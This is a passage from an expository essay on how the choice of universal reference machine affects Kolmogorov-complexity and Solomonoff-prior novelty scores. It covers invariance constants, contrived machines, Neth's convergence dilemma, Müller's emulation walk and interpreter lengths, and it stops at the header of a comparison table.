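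Convergence per bit is of limited help to a novelty detector, because the detector's threshold is normally a fixed number of bits. Take a million coin tosses containing one run of 500 zeros. A program can encode where the run starts in about 20 bits and its length in about 10, then copy the other 999,500 bits. This saves roughly 470 bits, minus the length of the program's instructions. The saving is well above a 20-bit threshold for rejecting a fair coin, but below a constant of 1,000 bits between reference machines. Adding more ordinary coin tosses does not increase it. The saving is only guaranteed to exceed the constant eventually if the irregularity continues through the data, as it does when the coin is slightly biased.

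### What no machine can do

Tailoring the reference machine has a limit. On any machine, fewer than 2^b objects can have programs shorter than b bits, because there are fewer than 2^b bit strings that short. As Delahaye and Zenil put it, any given string is compressible in some language, but no language compresses all strings.

For strings of 1,000 bits and a threshold of 20, this limits the flagged strings to about one in a million, in line with the false-alarm bound. But one in a million of 2^1000 strings is still an enormous number. Suppose someone has an archive of 2^30 records, about a billion, each with 1,000 patternless bits. They can build a machine that prints record number i when its program is a 0 followed by the 30 binary digits of i, and that runs U when the program starts with 1. Every record in the archive then has a program of at most 31 bits and scores at least 969. The machine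 has the whole archive built into it, more than a trillion bits. The counting limit allows this because it only restricts what share of all possible objects can be simple at once. Simple objects can still make up a large share of those that anybody has recorded.

The limit also applies in only one direction, since it prevents a machine from making most objects simple but not from making any number of them complex. A machine that requires a 1,000-bit header for every program is still universal, but every score falls by 1,000 bits. No string of 1,000 bits then scores above zero, so the detector avoids false alarms on these strings only because it never raises an alarm for them.

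### A margin around the threshold

The invariance theorem does protect some verdicts. Suppose a detector flags x when its score is at least t. Switching from U to V changes the score by at most c(U,V), where the constant now covers machines that also receive P. The two machines therefore give the same verdict whenever d_U(x) or d_V(x) differs from t by more than c(U,V).

No stronger result holds in general. The all-zero string scored 980 on U, 960 bits above the threshold of 20. A 960-bit header lowers its score to 20, which the detector still flags, but a 961-bit header reverses the verdict.

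The rule requires a value for c(U,V). Nobody can compute the smallest valid constant in general, but the length of the longer of the two interpreters is an upper bound. If that interpreter is 10 kilobytes long, the bound is 80,000 bits.

Even a modest constant can make it impossible to guarantee that any object goes unflagged on both machines. Let c(U,V) be 300 bits and the threshold 20. Both machines then flag every object that scores above 320 on U. But a guarantee that neither flags an object requires a score below -280 on U, and on a sensible machine no object scores that low, because a program can always use the model's ideal code with little added length. Raising the threshold to 320 fixes this but makes the test less sensitive. Objects that score below 20 on U are then unflagged on both machines, objects above 620 are flagged on both, and the scores in between don't settle whether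 the machines agree. The ten-digit sensor reading discussed earlier cannot score as high as 35 bits, so a flag at a threshold of 20 is guaranteed to hold on both machines only if the constant is below about 15 bits, which is less than two characters of program text.

Considering the two interpreters separately sharpens the rule. If V needs only a short string to imitate U, every strong outlier on U is also an outlier on V. The shortcut machine needs one bit to imitate U, so it keeps every flag that scores 21 or more on U and can only add false alarms. The header machine can only remove flags, because every program is longer on W than on U.

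### Machines fixed before the data

Useful machines can have much the same design as those built to reverse a verdict, which weakens the objection that nobody would use such machines. Delahaye and Zenil call them artificial and hope to exclude them by finding languages that are natural in some technical sense, which is itself difficult. In one design, a program that starts with 0 runs on U with some background text y as extra input, and a program that starts with 1 runs on U alone. If y is a patternless string x*, then x* becomes simple, and so do its near copies. Specifying which of its 1,000 bits has changed takes about 10 bits, plus a short instruction. If y is instead a catalogue of known faults, an engineer gets a sensible detector, because a record that matches a catalogued fault has a short program. Sterkenburg reports that Solomonoff long regarded the dependence on the machine as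 a serious flaw but eventually accepted the choice as a way to express prior information.

What separates the engineer from the cheat is when they chose y. If someone fixes V and then draws a record from the typical model, the false-alarm bound holds on V as it does on U. A shortcut to one patternless string of 1,000 bits produces a false alarm with probability 2^(-1000). Choosing V after seeing the record is like designing a bet after the election, and the remedy is similar. If a string s makes U behave like V, then K_U(x|P) ≤ |s| + K_V(x|P), and therefore

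d_V(x) - |s| ≤ d_U(x)

Subtracting the interpreter's length removes any advantage gained by hindsight. For the shortcut machine, s has at least 999 bits, which cancels the whole score of 999. The header machine's score is already too low, so no deduction can correct it. Anyone allowed to choose the machine after seeing the data can therefore always hide an outlier.

Romano and colleagues had a good reason to tailor a language. They wanted to study the patterns people leave when they try to produce random sequences, so they designed a small language with operations such as printing and repeating, but too weak to generate the digits of π, a regularity that people do not notice. Because the language is not universal, complexity in it can be computed. Sequences from human participants were less complex in this language than a computer's pseudorandom ones. The researchers also fitted the language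 to part of each person's output, and this predicted the person's later sequences better than an average fit did. Those later sequences could have shown that a fit was bad, but there is no such check on a machine built around the same string it is used to measure.

Choosing the machine in advance is a good rule, but two honest laboratories can each fix a reasonable machine before collecting any data and still disagree about a short record. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, accepts that reconstructing a machine after the fact is the wrong perspective on how to proceed in inference. But he objects that the theory justifies all universal machines equally, so it does not tell anyone which to adopt. He suspects that an argument for a particular machine is really an argument for particular assumptions about the data.

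Rathmanner and Hutter defend the universal prior by arguing that the choice of machine matters only for short sequences, and that putting prior knowledge before the data, in the extreme case all of science, largely removes the problem. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, notes the related reply that different versions of the prior converge with more data, but argues that this is hard to reconcile with the use of computable approximations, which do not always converge. Convergence also doesn't help a detector that must judge a single record.

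If both machines receive the same prior knowledge as a text y when computing a novelty score, their complexities for x can still differ by up to c(U,V), however long y is. The text helps reduce this difference if it contains a manual for each machine, since a short instruction to consult the manual can then replace an interpreter. This might bring two ordinary programming languages much closer together, but it would not help with the header machine, which needs its k extra bits whatever its input.

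## Surprise under the Solomonoff prior

Randomness deficiency needs a typical model P to score anything, while Solomonoff's theory of prediction needs only the data seen so far. The universal prior gives every continuation of a sequence some probability, and a continuation with a low probability is surprising. Supporters of the theory usually answer the problem of choosing a machine by saying that the priors of different machines converge as data accumulate. But it is the probabilities that converge, and a novelty score is the logarithm of a probability. Two tiny probabilities can be almost equal in absolute terms while their logarithms are far apart.

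### A score learned from past data

For prediction, let the reference machine U print its output one symbol at a time, without ever erasing a symbol, and allow it to run forever. M_U(x) is the probability that its output begins with x when its program consists of coin tosses. If x is the past and a is a possible next symbol, the predicted probability of a is

M_U(a|x) = M_U(xa) / M_U(x)

and the surprise of a is -log2 M_U(a|x). (The probabilities of the possible next symbols can add up to less than 1, because the machine may stop printing.)

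The surprises along a sequence add up to -log2 M_U of the whole sequence, because the intermediate terms cancel. A program of length |p| that prints the sequence contributes 2^(-|p|) to M_U, so the total surprise is at most the length of the shortest such program. If a 200-bit program generates the data, the total never exceeds 200 bits, no matter how long the sequence is. A detector with a threshold of 20 bits therefore raises at most ten false alarms.

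Noisy data have no such limit. Each toss of a fair coin adds about one bit, so a record of 20 tosses scores about 20 bits whatever it contains. Surprise is the first term of the randomness deficiency, with a learned distribution in place of P. It lacks the second term, so it works better for judging a single next symbol than a long, noisy record.

Hutter (2007) proves in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* that after n ones, the predicted probability of a zero is 2^(-K_U(n)), up to a constant factor. The surprise of a zero that breaks the run is therefore K_U(n), up to an additive constant. Roughly, this is because a program that prints n ones and then a zero has to specify n.

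Oddly, a break counts as less novel when it comes after a simple number of repetitions. Rathmanner and Hutter compare a break after 1,000,000 ones with a break after 982,093, a number with no obvious short description. Which numbers count as simple depends on U. If U needs 12 bits to specify the first number and 25 to specify the second, the second break scores 13 bits more. Hutter finds this less absurd than it looks, because things do happen at special numbers, as when people feared widespread software failures on 1 January 2000. He also points out that we seldom know exactly how many observations came before, and that averaging over the possible counts smooths out the differences. A machine that numbers its log entries records the exact count, though, so the differences would remain in its scores.

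### Mixtures, dominance and the total error

Up to a constant factor, M_U equals a weighted average, or mixture, of all computable probability distributions over sequences:

M_U(x) ≈ Σ 2^(-K_U(ν)) ν(x)

Here ν runs over the distributions and K_U(ν) is the length of the shortest program that computes ν. The sum also includes distributions that a program can only approximate from below. When a new symbol arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of each ν by the probability ν gave to that symbol and then rescales the weights, so distributions that predict badly lose weight.

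Like the universal test, the mixture dominates each of its members. For any computable distribution μ, it assigns each sequence x at least 2^(-K_U(μ)) μ(x). Taking logarithms shows that the total surprise under the mixture exceeds that under μ by at most K_U(μ) bits. Sterkenburg stresses that this bound holds for every sequence, including those that μ did not generate. It guarantees performance relative to μ without assuming anything about where the data come from.

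Solomonoff's bound on prediction errors follows if μ does generate the data. The average excess surprise at one step is the relative entropy between the next-symbol probabilities of μ and those of the mixture. For binary data, this relative entropy, in natural units, is at least the square of the difference between the two probabilities of a one. Adding up the steps gives

Σ E[(M_U(1|past) - μ(1|past))²] ≤ K_U(μ) ln 2 + O(1)

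where the sum runs over all steps and E is the average over sequences drawn from μ. An infinite sum of squares can stay finite only if the squares tend to zero, so the predictions converge to the correct probabilities.

The reference machine affects the bound through K_U(μ). If μ has a 100-bit program on U, the squared errors add up to at most 69, leaving out the O(1) term. An error larger than 0.1 contributes more than 0.01 to this sum, so on average there are fewer than 7,000 such errors. If another machine V needs a 1,000-bit interpreter for U's programs, K_V(μ) may be as high as 1,100 bits, and the limit on the number of such errors rises to about 76,000. Both limits are finite, but neither determines when the errors will happen.

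### Two machines after a thousand zeros

Neth illustrates the choice of machine with a run of zeros. On what he calls a "natural" machine, the program that prints zeros forever is shorter than the program that prints some zeros and then ones. On a "gruesome" machine, the first program is longer. The name comes from Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue", which applies to green things already observed and to blue things not yet observed. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, but the two words lead to different predictions about the next one.

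The shortcut machine described earlier becomes a gruesome machine V if its built-in output is 1,000 zeros followed by endless ones. A first bit of 0 selects this output, and a first bit of 1 runs U as before. Then M_V(x) is half of M_U(x), plus 1/2 if x is a beginning of the built-in sequence. Suppose M_U assigns 1,000 zeros a probability of 2^(-10), and a one after them a conditional probability of 2^(-20). The next symbol has the following surprise on the two machines.

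| Next symbol after 1,000 zeros | Surprise on U | Surprise on V |
|---|---|---|
| Another zero | nearly 0 bits | 10 bits |
| A one | 20 bits | nearly 0 bits |

With a surprise threshold of 8 bits, U flags the 1 and V flags the 0. The machines are fairly similar, since V can simulate U with one extra bit. U needs at least 29 bits to simulate V, about four characters of program text.

If the next symbol is a zero, it rules out the built-in sequence. M_V is then exactly half of M_U for every continuation. The factor of one half cancels in the predicted probabilities, so after this one error V always predicts the same as U.

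The two machines also have nearly the same total surprise if the zeros never end. Under U, the first 1,000 zeros contribute 10 bits and the next one contributes almost nothing. Under V, the first 1,000 contribute 1 bit and the next one contributes 10. Someone who cares about average prediction can ignore the one-bit difference in the totals. The timing matters for a novelty detector, because the 1,001st zero would count as routine under U but as an event under V.

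A machine can have more than one such sequence built in. Each correct symbol with a predicted probability of 1/2 or less adds at least one bit to the total surprise, which is at most the length of V's shortest program for endless zeros. If that program is 1,000 bits long, this can happen at most 1,000 times.

### Merging, and putting science before the data

According to the convergence reply, such differences disappear with enough data. Neth derives this from a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins. The theorem uses the total variation distance between two distributions, which is the largest difference in their probabilities for any single event, including events about the whole infinite future. If every event with positive probability under p also has positive probability under q, then the distance between p and q tends to zero as both are updated on the same data, with probability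 1 under p. Neth first rescales the Solomonoff priors so that their probabilities add up to 1. Any two of these priors dominate each other, so the condition holds in both directions, and the priors of U and V therefore merge almost surely.

"Almost surely" allows exceptions. Hutter and Muchnik (2007), in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Loef Random Sequences*, construct a sequence that passes every computable test of randomness for its source, and a universal prior whose predictions still fail to converge on that sequence. Sterkenburg reports more generally that for every pair of Solomonoff priors, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge to the same values. These sequences are a problem for the claim that the choice of machine eventually stops mattering in every possible world. They matter less in practice, since no computable source produces them with positive probability.

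A more practical difficulty is that the theorem doesn't specify when the priors must agree. To address this, Rathmanner and Hutter propose supplying prior knowledge, perhaps all of science, before the data. One way is to write the knowledge y in front of the data x and predict the continuation of yx. Another is to give the machine y as a separate input, so that hypotheses that are simple given y get more weight. They consider the two methods nearly equivalent in theory, and recommend the first when y consists of earlier observations and the second when y is a partial theory.

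A bound on future errors supports this proposal. After n symbols, the expected sum of later errors (measured by a distance similar to the squared difference) is at most

(K_U(μ|x) + K_U(n)) ln 2 + O(1)

where x is now everything observed so far. Rathmanner and Hutter's example is a source that repeats one complex image, with a complexity of about a million bits. The original bound allows something like a million errors. Once the image has appeared, a very short program can say "repeat it", so the new bound allows only a few. In the same way, a library of science would make many hypotheses about a new experiment short. But the O(1) term still depends on the machine, however large the library.

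Length alone does not bring agreement on the next symbol either. Choose a number N and build a machine V that runs U on the rest of the program whether the first bit is 0 or 1. If the first bit is 0, however, V stops U after N symbols and prints ones from then on. For every sequence of up to N symbols, M_V equals M_U exactly, so N symbols of science would reveal no difference between the machines. Then, at the next step,

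M_V(1|past) = 1/2 + M_U(1|past)/2

A one at this step has a surprise of at most 1 bit on V, even if its surprise on U is 40 bits. After a zero, the two machines agree again at every later step.

V is contrived, and its predictions differ from U's at only one point in the sequence unless ones follow. Over a long sequence, the choice between U and V hardly affects the average quality of prediction. This is enough to support Rathmanner and Hutter's claim that prediction would be mostly unaffected, but a detector needs a guarantee for each individual record. Prior knowledge helps when it contradicts the programs on which two machines differ, as the 1,001st zero did, but a library may contain nothing that contradicts them.

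### Small probabilities and large scores

Even where two priors have merged, their novelty scores can differ, as an example from ordinary statistics shows. Laplace estimated the probability that the sun will not rise tomorrow using a prior that gives equal weight to every possible frequency of sunrise. After n sunrises, this probability is 1/(n + 2). He assumed 5,000 years of sunrises, or 1,826,213 days, which makes the surprise of a failure 20.8 bits. Hutter considers a prior that puts half its weight on the hypothesis that the sun always rises. The probability of a failure is then 1/(n + 2)², and its surprise is 41.6 bits.

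Both rules assign a probability close to 1 to the sun rising tomorrow, and the two probabilities differ by less than one in a million. With a threshold of 30 bits, only the second rule would flag a failed sunrise. As the number of past sunrises n grows, the probabilities get closer together, but the gap between the scores for a failed sunrise, log2(n + 2), widens.

The same thing can happen with two universal priors. Let V print zeros forever if its program starts with 0, run U on the rest if its program starts with 31 ones, and print nothing otherwise. V is universal. After n zeros, M_V is about 1/2, nearly all of it from the built-in program. The probability that V prints n zeros and then a one is 2^(-31) times the corresponding probability on U. Suppose that M_U(n zeros) has levelled off at about 2^(-10). Dividing one probability by the other gives

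M_V(1|n zeros) ≈ 2^(-40) M_U(1|n zeros)

When U assigns a one probability 2^(-20), V assigns it 2^(-60). The two priors merge in the full sense of Blackwell and Dubins, since under both the probability that the zeros will continue forever approaches 1. Yet a one is 40 bits more surprising under V than under U, and further zeros do not reduce the gap.

If V imitates U with a string r and U imitates V with a string s, the gap in surprise between the machines is at most |r| + |s| bits for any next symbol after any past. This is because the ratio of M_U to M_V stays between 2^(-|s|) and 2^|r| both before and after the new symbol. In the example, r has 31 bits and s has at least 9, so the gap of 40 bits reaches this limit if s has exactly 9 bits. The invariance constant thus reappears in the score for a single symbol, and more data do not reduce it.

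Hutter's convergence theorem shows that if μ generates the data, the difference between the universal prior's prediction and the true probability tends to zero for every possible symbol, while their ratio tends to 1 for the symbol that actually occurs. A novelty is typically a symbol that has not been occurring, so the result about ratios does not cover it.

Dominance does constrain the scores of rare events that recur. Suppose an event has a true probability of 2^(-20) at each step, while V gives it 2^(-60). V then scores each occurrence 40 bits higher than μ does, and dominance limits the average total excess to K_V(μ), up to a constant. If K_V(μ) is 1,000 bits, this error can last about 27 million steps on average, during which the event happens about 26 times. After that, V's score has to move closer to the true 20 bits. Two machines will therefore eventually give similar scores to a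 fault that recurs every few months, but operators already know about such faults.

For an event that the source never produces, the predicted probability tends to zero on both machines, so its surprise eventually passes any fixed threshold. Merging guarantees this, at least when there are only a few possible next symbols, but it may take a long time. V loses at least 1.44 × 2^(-20) bits at each step where it gives an impossible symbol a probability of at least 2^(-20) (a surprise of at most 20 bits). A limit of 1,000 bits on the total loss allows more than 700 million such steps, and each extra bit in the surprise threshold doubles that number.

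Whole records are harder to handle. If an ordinary sensor record takes 300 bits to encode, such records have probabilities around 2^(-300), and a useful threshold must be above 300 bits. Two priors can then assign every event probabilities that differ by at most 10^(-12) and still put a strange record on opposite sides of the threshold.

### Putnam's sequence and Neth's dilemma

Nobody can compute these priors, but running more and more programs gives rising lower estimates of M_U(x) and M_U(xa). The predicted probability of a is the ratio M_U(xa)/M_U(x), so an estimate of it can be too high or too low. Sterkenburg gives a short proof that no method of approximation can fix this. Suppose a program produced estimates of the predicted probabilities that only rise towards the true values. We could then print ones until the estimate for another one exceeded 1/2, print a zero instead, and repeat.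 The result would be a computable sequence on which the universal prior is badly wrong infinitely often, which contradicts Solomonoff's bound. If we stop the calculation early, we therefore can't tell whether the surprise score is too high or too low.

A usable detector needs a distribution p that a program can compute. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed the drawback of this requirement in a 1963 critique of Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction. Given p, we can construct a sequence D that starts with 0. At each later step, we compute the probability that p gives to a 1 after the symbols so far. If it is below 1/2, the next symbol is 1, and otherwise it is 0.

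D is computable because p is. After the first symbol, p never gives the next symbol of D a probability above 1/2, so each one has a surprise of at least one bit. The total after n symbols is at least n - 1 bits, and the whole infinite sequence has probability zero. A simple program generates D, but p predicts it no better than random guessing would. Neth gives the simplest case, in which p treats every symbol as a fair coin toss and D is all zeros.

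Putnam's argument in this form does not apply to M_U, because the probabilities needed to construct D are not computable. The universal prior gives positive probability to every computable sequence, but by Putnam's theorem no computable distribution does. Neth uses this contrast to argue that supporters of the prior cannot combine the convergence reply with computable approximations, their usual answer to the objection that the prior is not computable.

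Let p and q be two computable approximations, which may start from different machines or approximate the same prior by different methods. Each gives probability zero to its own Putnam sequence, but p may well give positive probability to the sequence that defeats q. If it does, the condition of the Blackwell-Dubins theorem fails. Neth cites a 2018 proof by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that p must then give positive probability to p and q polarizing, meaning that the total variation distance between them tends to 1 as both are updated on the same data.

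Two simple distributions show how this affects a novelty score. Let q be the fair coin, and let p put half its weight on the fair coin and half on endless zeros. After 20 zeros, a one has a surprise of 1 bit under q and about 21 bits under p. After 1,000 zeros, it has a surprise of 1 bit under q and about 1,001 bits under p. The gap in surprise between two computable distributions can thus grow without limit as data accumulate, whereas the lengths of the interpreters limit the gap between two universal priors at every step.

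So Neth's dilemma is that supporters can keep convergence and accept a prior that cannot guide anybody, or use approximations and give up the guarantee that these will eventually agree. He considers avoiding the dilemma by admitting only approximations that agree about which events have probability zero. Those would eventually agree in their predictions, but they would all rule out some of the same computable sequences in advance. Solomonoff's prior was meant to avoid substantive assumptions of that kind.

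Neth also answers an anonymous referee's objection that someone's real probabilities might be those of a Solomonoff prior, with the approximation serving only as a tool for reporting them. He grants that this would avoid the problem if anyone could have an uncomputable prior. He doubts that anyone can, because it seems plausible that a physical system can represent and act on only a computable one. He does not claim to have settled what it takes for an agent to have a particular prior. The question matters little for a detector, because its alarm depends on the number the program calculates.

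In his 2026 assessment, Sterkenburg accepts Neth's observation and argues that we can't keep the ideal within reach by improving the approximation whenever there is time. Each prediction has a deadline, so something has to determine when the calculation stops. If a computable rule determines it, the whole procedure is a computable predictor and Putnam's argument applies. If no computable rule does, the procedure is no more usable than the prior itself. He also sees little reason to prefer Solomonoff's prior once we give up on computing it. A plain mixture of all computable distributions is just as reliable on computable sources, and its probabilities add up to 1 without rescaling.

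The dilemma shows that approximations need not agree, but two in actual use may still agree well on the data they are applied to if they share most of their assumptions. Sterkenburg objects that the word "approximation" rules out no computable prediction method. For any such method, one can build a universal machine on which cutting the calculation short yields that method. Choosing to approximate the Solomonoff prior therefore does not narrow down the choice of score unless there is an independent reason to prefer one machine.

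## Searches for a natural reference machine

In 1965 Kolmogorov predicted that complexities measured on "reasonable" machines would differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands, but he doubted that anyone could single out one such machine without some arbitrariness. He thought the complexity of *War and Peace* would still be well defined for practical purposes, but a difference of hundreds of bits is large for a 300-bit sensor record. If all such records are equally likely under the typical model, none can score above 300 bits. With a threshold of 20 bits and a difference of up to 200 bits between two machines, a flag raised on one is sure to hold on the other only if the record has a program of at most 80 bits, or ten characters, on the first. If the difference can reach 280 bits, no flag is sure to hold on both machines.

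Leonid Levin set a stricter standard in 1977, because complexity often appears as an exponent. Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025), in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, illustrate this by turning the randomness deficiency into an effective p-value for an event A with complexity C(A) and probability Pr[A] under the typical model:

2^C(A) × Pr[A]

An error of 30 bits in C(A) changes this value by a factor of a billion. Levin therefore accepted a constant in such cases only if it was in the tens of bits. A few bits would be ideal, but he thought this would take a very explicit idea of what "natural" means. He sketched a construction that he expected to stay within a few hundred bits of other natural methods, and perhaps within several tens. Bauwens and colleagues know of no later use of it, practical or theoretical.

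### The length of real interpreters

An interpreter for one language written in another gives an upper bound on the constant between them. Tromp (2006), in *Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic*, looked for languages in which such interpreters are very short. In the lambda calculus, every program is a function, and larger programs are built only by defining a new function or applying one function to another. Tromp writes a definition as 00 followed by its body, and an application as 01 followed by its two parts. A variable is a row of ones ending in a zero, and the number of ones shows which enclosing definition it belongs to. The function that returns its input unchanged is the four-bit program 0010.

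Combinatory logic is simpler still. It has no variables, only two built-in functions, S and K, which Tromp writes as 00 and 01, and application, which he writes as 1. He gives the following lengths, including those of two machines by other people for comparison.

| Interpreter or universal machine | Length in bits |
|---|---|
| Combinatory logic, written in binary lambda calculus | 130 |
| Binary lambda calculus, written in itself | 210 |
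| Combinatory logic, written in itself | 263 |
| Binary lambda calculus, written in combinatory logic | 617 |
| Brainfuck, a language with eight instructions, written in itself | 1,269 |
| Roger Penrose's universal Turing machine | 5,495 |

Complexity in binary lambda calculus is thus at most 130 bits above complexity in combinatory logic, and at most 617 bits below it. (Tromp states the second figure without proof.) These bounds agree with Kolmogorov's guess of hundreds of bits, but the two languages are closely related and were both designed to be small. Even for such similar languages, the 617-bit bound is twice the length of the sensor record.

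Fixed overhead within one language can be just as large. The prefix version of Tromp's machine needs a routine to recognise where a quoted string ends. His general bound for an arbitrary string is 413 bits plus the string in a form that marks its own end, or about 730 bits in total for a 300-bit string. Adding instructions to a language changes this overhead. Gregory Chaitin proved a basic theorem about the complexity of pairs with a 2,872-bit program in his own version of LISP, then cut the program to 2,104 bits by building one more operation into the language.

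Everyday languages are further apart. Bédard notes that the constant between LISP and Python may be large but gives no value. Bauwens and colleagues offer a rough estimate from the era of 8-bit computers, when an interpreter for a language such as Pascal could fit into several kilobytes. That suggests constants of 10,000 to 100,000 bits, the range that Kolmogorov hoped to avoid. LambdaLisp, an implementation of LISP in binary lambda calculus, takes 163,654 bits, though it has many features that a minimal interpreter could omit. These figures are upper bounds. A shorter interpreter may exist, and two languages may agree closely on most objects even if the shortest interpreter is long.

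A short self-interpreter is not a sign that a language is natural, because a designer could add an instruction that interprets the language's own programs. It is also hard to know whether a self-interpreter is the shortest possible. Tromp conjectured that 210 bits was the minimum for any binary form of the lambda calculus, but Justine (2022) reports a lambda-calculus machine that implements itself in 170 bits.

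### Computers that emulate one another

Bauwens and colleagues prove that Solomonoff's stricter definition of "universal" allows the same complexity functions as Kolmogorov's. Kolmogorov required only that a machine's complexities exceed those of any other machine by at most a constant. Solomonoff required the machine to imitate any other after reading a fixed string. For every machine that meets Kolmogorov's condition, another meets Solomonoff's and gives every string the same complexity. In their proof for plain complexity, there is some number d such that no program starting with d zeros is ever the shortest program for any string, so one can put a whole universal machine behind those zeros without changing any complexity.

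Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010), tried to rank the machines instead. He started from a shortcut machine V with a built-in string x*. V needs one bit to emulate an ordinary machine U, but U needs a copy of x* to emulate V. He reasoned that unnatural computers are generally hard to emulate, so a random process of emulation should rarely pick one.

The process feeds random bits to a universal computer. Once a computer C has read a bit b, its behavior on the rest of the input defines another computer D, with D(y) = C(by) for every y. The process moves from C to D and repeats. At least one of the two possible bits leads to a universal computer. If both do, the process chooses between them with equal probability. If only one does, it takes that one.

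Müller hoped that this walk would have a stationary distribution μ, which gives each universal computer a share that one more step leaves unchanged:

μ(U) = Σ μ(V) P(V moves to U), summed over all universal computers V

One could then average the universal priors m_U, weighting each machine U by its share μ(U). The probability of x would be Σ μ(U) m_U(x), and its negative logarithm would be a measure of complexity that is not tied to any one machine.

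A walk between two machines shows how this could cancel the advantage of a shortcut. Let x* have 1,000 patternless bits, and suppose that V turns into U with probability 1/2 while U turns into V with probability 2^(-1000). In the long run the walk enters V as often as it leaves, so it spends about 2^(-999) of its time there. V prints x* with probability about 1/2, so it contributes about 2^(-1000) to the average probability of x*, the same as U. These contributions add up to about 2^(-999), so the averaged complexity of x* is about 999 bits, even though V has a one-bit program for it.

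On the set of all universal computers, however, the walk has no stationary distribution. To prove this, Müller builds a computer M1 that cuts its input into blocks of one bit, two bits, three bits and so on. When it meets a block containing only zeros, it runs U on whatever follows. If the first block is a 1, M1 goes on to behave like a computer M2 that starts with the two-bit block. If that block isn't 00, M2 turns into M3, and so on. Each of these computers is universal, because the right number of zeros makes it run U. But random input contains those zeros with probability 1/2 at M1, 1/4 at M2 and 1/8 at M3. The probability of never meeting an all-zero block is

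(1 - 1/2)(1 - 1/4)(1 - 1/8)... ≈ 0.289

So a walk that reaches M1 has more than a one in four chance of never returning. The long-run probability of being at any given computer is then zero, so there is no stationary distribution, because its probabilities would have to add up to 1. Müller compares M1 to a computer virus, since each computer in the series mostly emulates slightly modified copies of itself.

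### Renaming the outputs

A wider consequence of Müller's second proof is that a stationary distribution on the set of all computers would give every string probability zero. Let σ be a computable one-to-one renaming of all strings, and let σU be the computer that runs U and then renames the output. Reading a bit changes σU in the same way as it changes U, so the two have equivalent positions in the walk, and a stationary distribution would have to give them equal probability. Each string would then be as probable as every string it could be renamed to. There are infinitely many of those, so the probability of each would have to be zero.

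He gives renaming a physical meaning with the example of a box of gas. Defining the complexity of the gas's exact state requires writing the state as a string, which could list either the particles' positions or their velocities first. A computable renaming relates any two such formats. Rathmanner and Hutter similarly argue that agreeing on a natural machine is equivalent to agreeing on a natural encoding.

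Müller's theorems don't establish his general conclusion that every attempt to remove the constant must fail. The symmetry argument applies to a ranking that depends only on which computers emulate which, and with what input, because renaming the outputs leaves those relations unchanged. A ranking could also use the physical size of a computer or the length of its manual, and renaming might change either. The general conclusion is therefore an argument that anyone proposing such a ranking would have to justify preferring one way of writing down objects over another.

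The theorems also don't establish how large the remaining ambiguity must be. Swapping positions and velocities takes a few instructions, so it changes complexity only slightly. If we could limit the renamings to simple ones, the leftover constant might be tolerable. But we need a reference machine to measure how simple a renaming is, and the search was meant to find a natural one.

The method does work for some smaller classes of computers. Müller picks a short string u and a universal computer U that can emulate every other computer without using u. He modifies all the computers so that whenever u appears in the input, they reset and run U on what follows. Random input keeps producing u, so the walk keeps returning to the modified version of U, and a stationary distribution exists. If u has 10 bits, the modified U has a stationary probability of at least 2^(-10), or about one in a thousand.

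Averaging over a class can remove quirks of single machines. If a class contains, for every computer, another that prints the opposite bits, then 10111 and 01000 have the same probability. But the result depends on u and U. Müller's bounds put every string's averaged complexity at most 10 bits above its complexity on the modified U. If U is a shortcut machine with a one-bit program for x*, the averaged complexity of x* is at most 11 bits. Renaming the outputs of a class that works gives another class that works equally well, so no class is uniquely natural. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, a later paper on the choice of machine, calls the attempt "remarkable but unsuccessful".

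### A short compiler to an agreed machine

People could instead agree on one machine U and accept only machines close to it. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) considers this requirement, which it credits to Hutter. A candidate V must have a short compiler on U, meaning a short string that makes U behave like V, which excludes the shortcut machine. The paper also considers requiring a short string that makes V behave like U, which excludes the header machine. If both strings are at most 50 bits long, V's scores stay within 50 bits of U's, and the scores of any two accepted machines differ by at most 100 bits.

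The paper objects that this only moves the choice to the agreed machine, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) repeats the objection. Suppose the group had agreed on the shortcut machine. The same two demands would then exclude U, because U still needs 1,000 bits to imitate the shortcut machine. The criterion measures the distance between machines but doesn't determine which one the others should be measured from. It still has some practical use, because two laboratories can show that their machines are close by exchanging interpreters, without settling which machine is natural.

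*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) accepts that the choice of reference machine is a matter of agreement. It proposes a minimal "Schelling point" machine, one that people choose because they expect others to choose it too. Each person's knowledge goes into an oracle, a store of information that the machine can consult. The oracle also holds interpreters for the person's preferred languages, so a program needs only a pointer to the right one. The proofs rely on a few special machines. If the reference machine U has short interpreters for these, the constants hidden in the theorems stay small, and the paper concludes that the exact choice of U matters little.

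That conclusion applies to the paper's theorems, but two laboratories with different oracles can still give the same record very different scores, and the paper's bounds include a term for the oracle's influence. The proposal therefore moves much of the disagreement from the machine to a stated body of knowledge. This is an improvement for a novelty detector, because engineers can more easily argue about whether a catalogue of known faults belongs in the oracle than about the merits of a Turing machine.

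*Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) proposes using the physical universe as the reference machine, so that nobody has to choose one. A message's complexity is then the volume of the smallest machine that can compute it. Müller's symmetry argument does not rule this measure out, because a renaming may need extra hardware. But no one knows how to find the smallest machine for a given sensor record, and someone still has to decide which physical state counts as the output. The paper also reports that Solomonoff found an objective universal device but dismissed it because it contained no prior information.

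### Counting the outputs of small machines

The coding theorem implies that random programs often produce the strings that have short programs, so one can look for such strings by running many small programs and counting their outputs. Delahaye and Zenil did this with all 4,096 Turing machines that have two states and two symbols, and with the 256 elementary cellular automata. A Turing machine moves along a tape, reading and writing one cell at a time, and each of these machines has a table of only four rules. An elementary cellular automaton updates a whole row of cells at once, and each cell's new value depends on its own old value and those of its two neighbours.

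For strings of n bits, the machines ran for 10n steps. Each Turing machine started once on a tape of zeros and once on a tape of ones. Each automaton started once with a single 1 among zeros and once with a single 0 among ones. Delahaye and Zenil grouped every string with its mirror image and its bitwise opposite, then used Spearman's coefficient to compare how the two kinds of machine ranked the groups by frequency. The coefficient is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones.

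| String length | Possible groups | Groups compared | Spearman coefficient |
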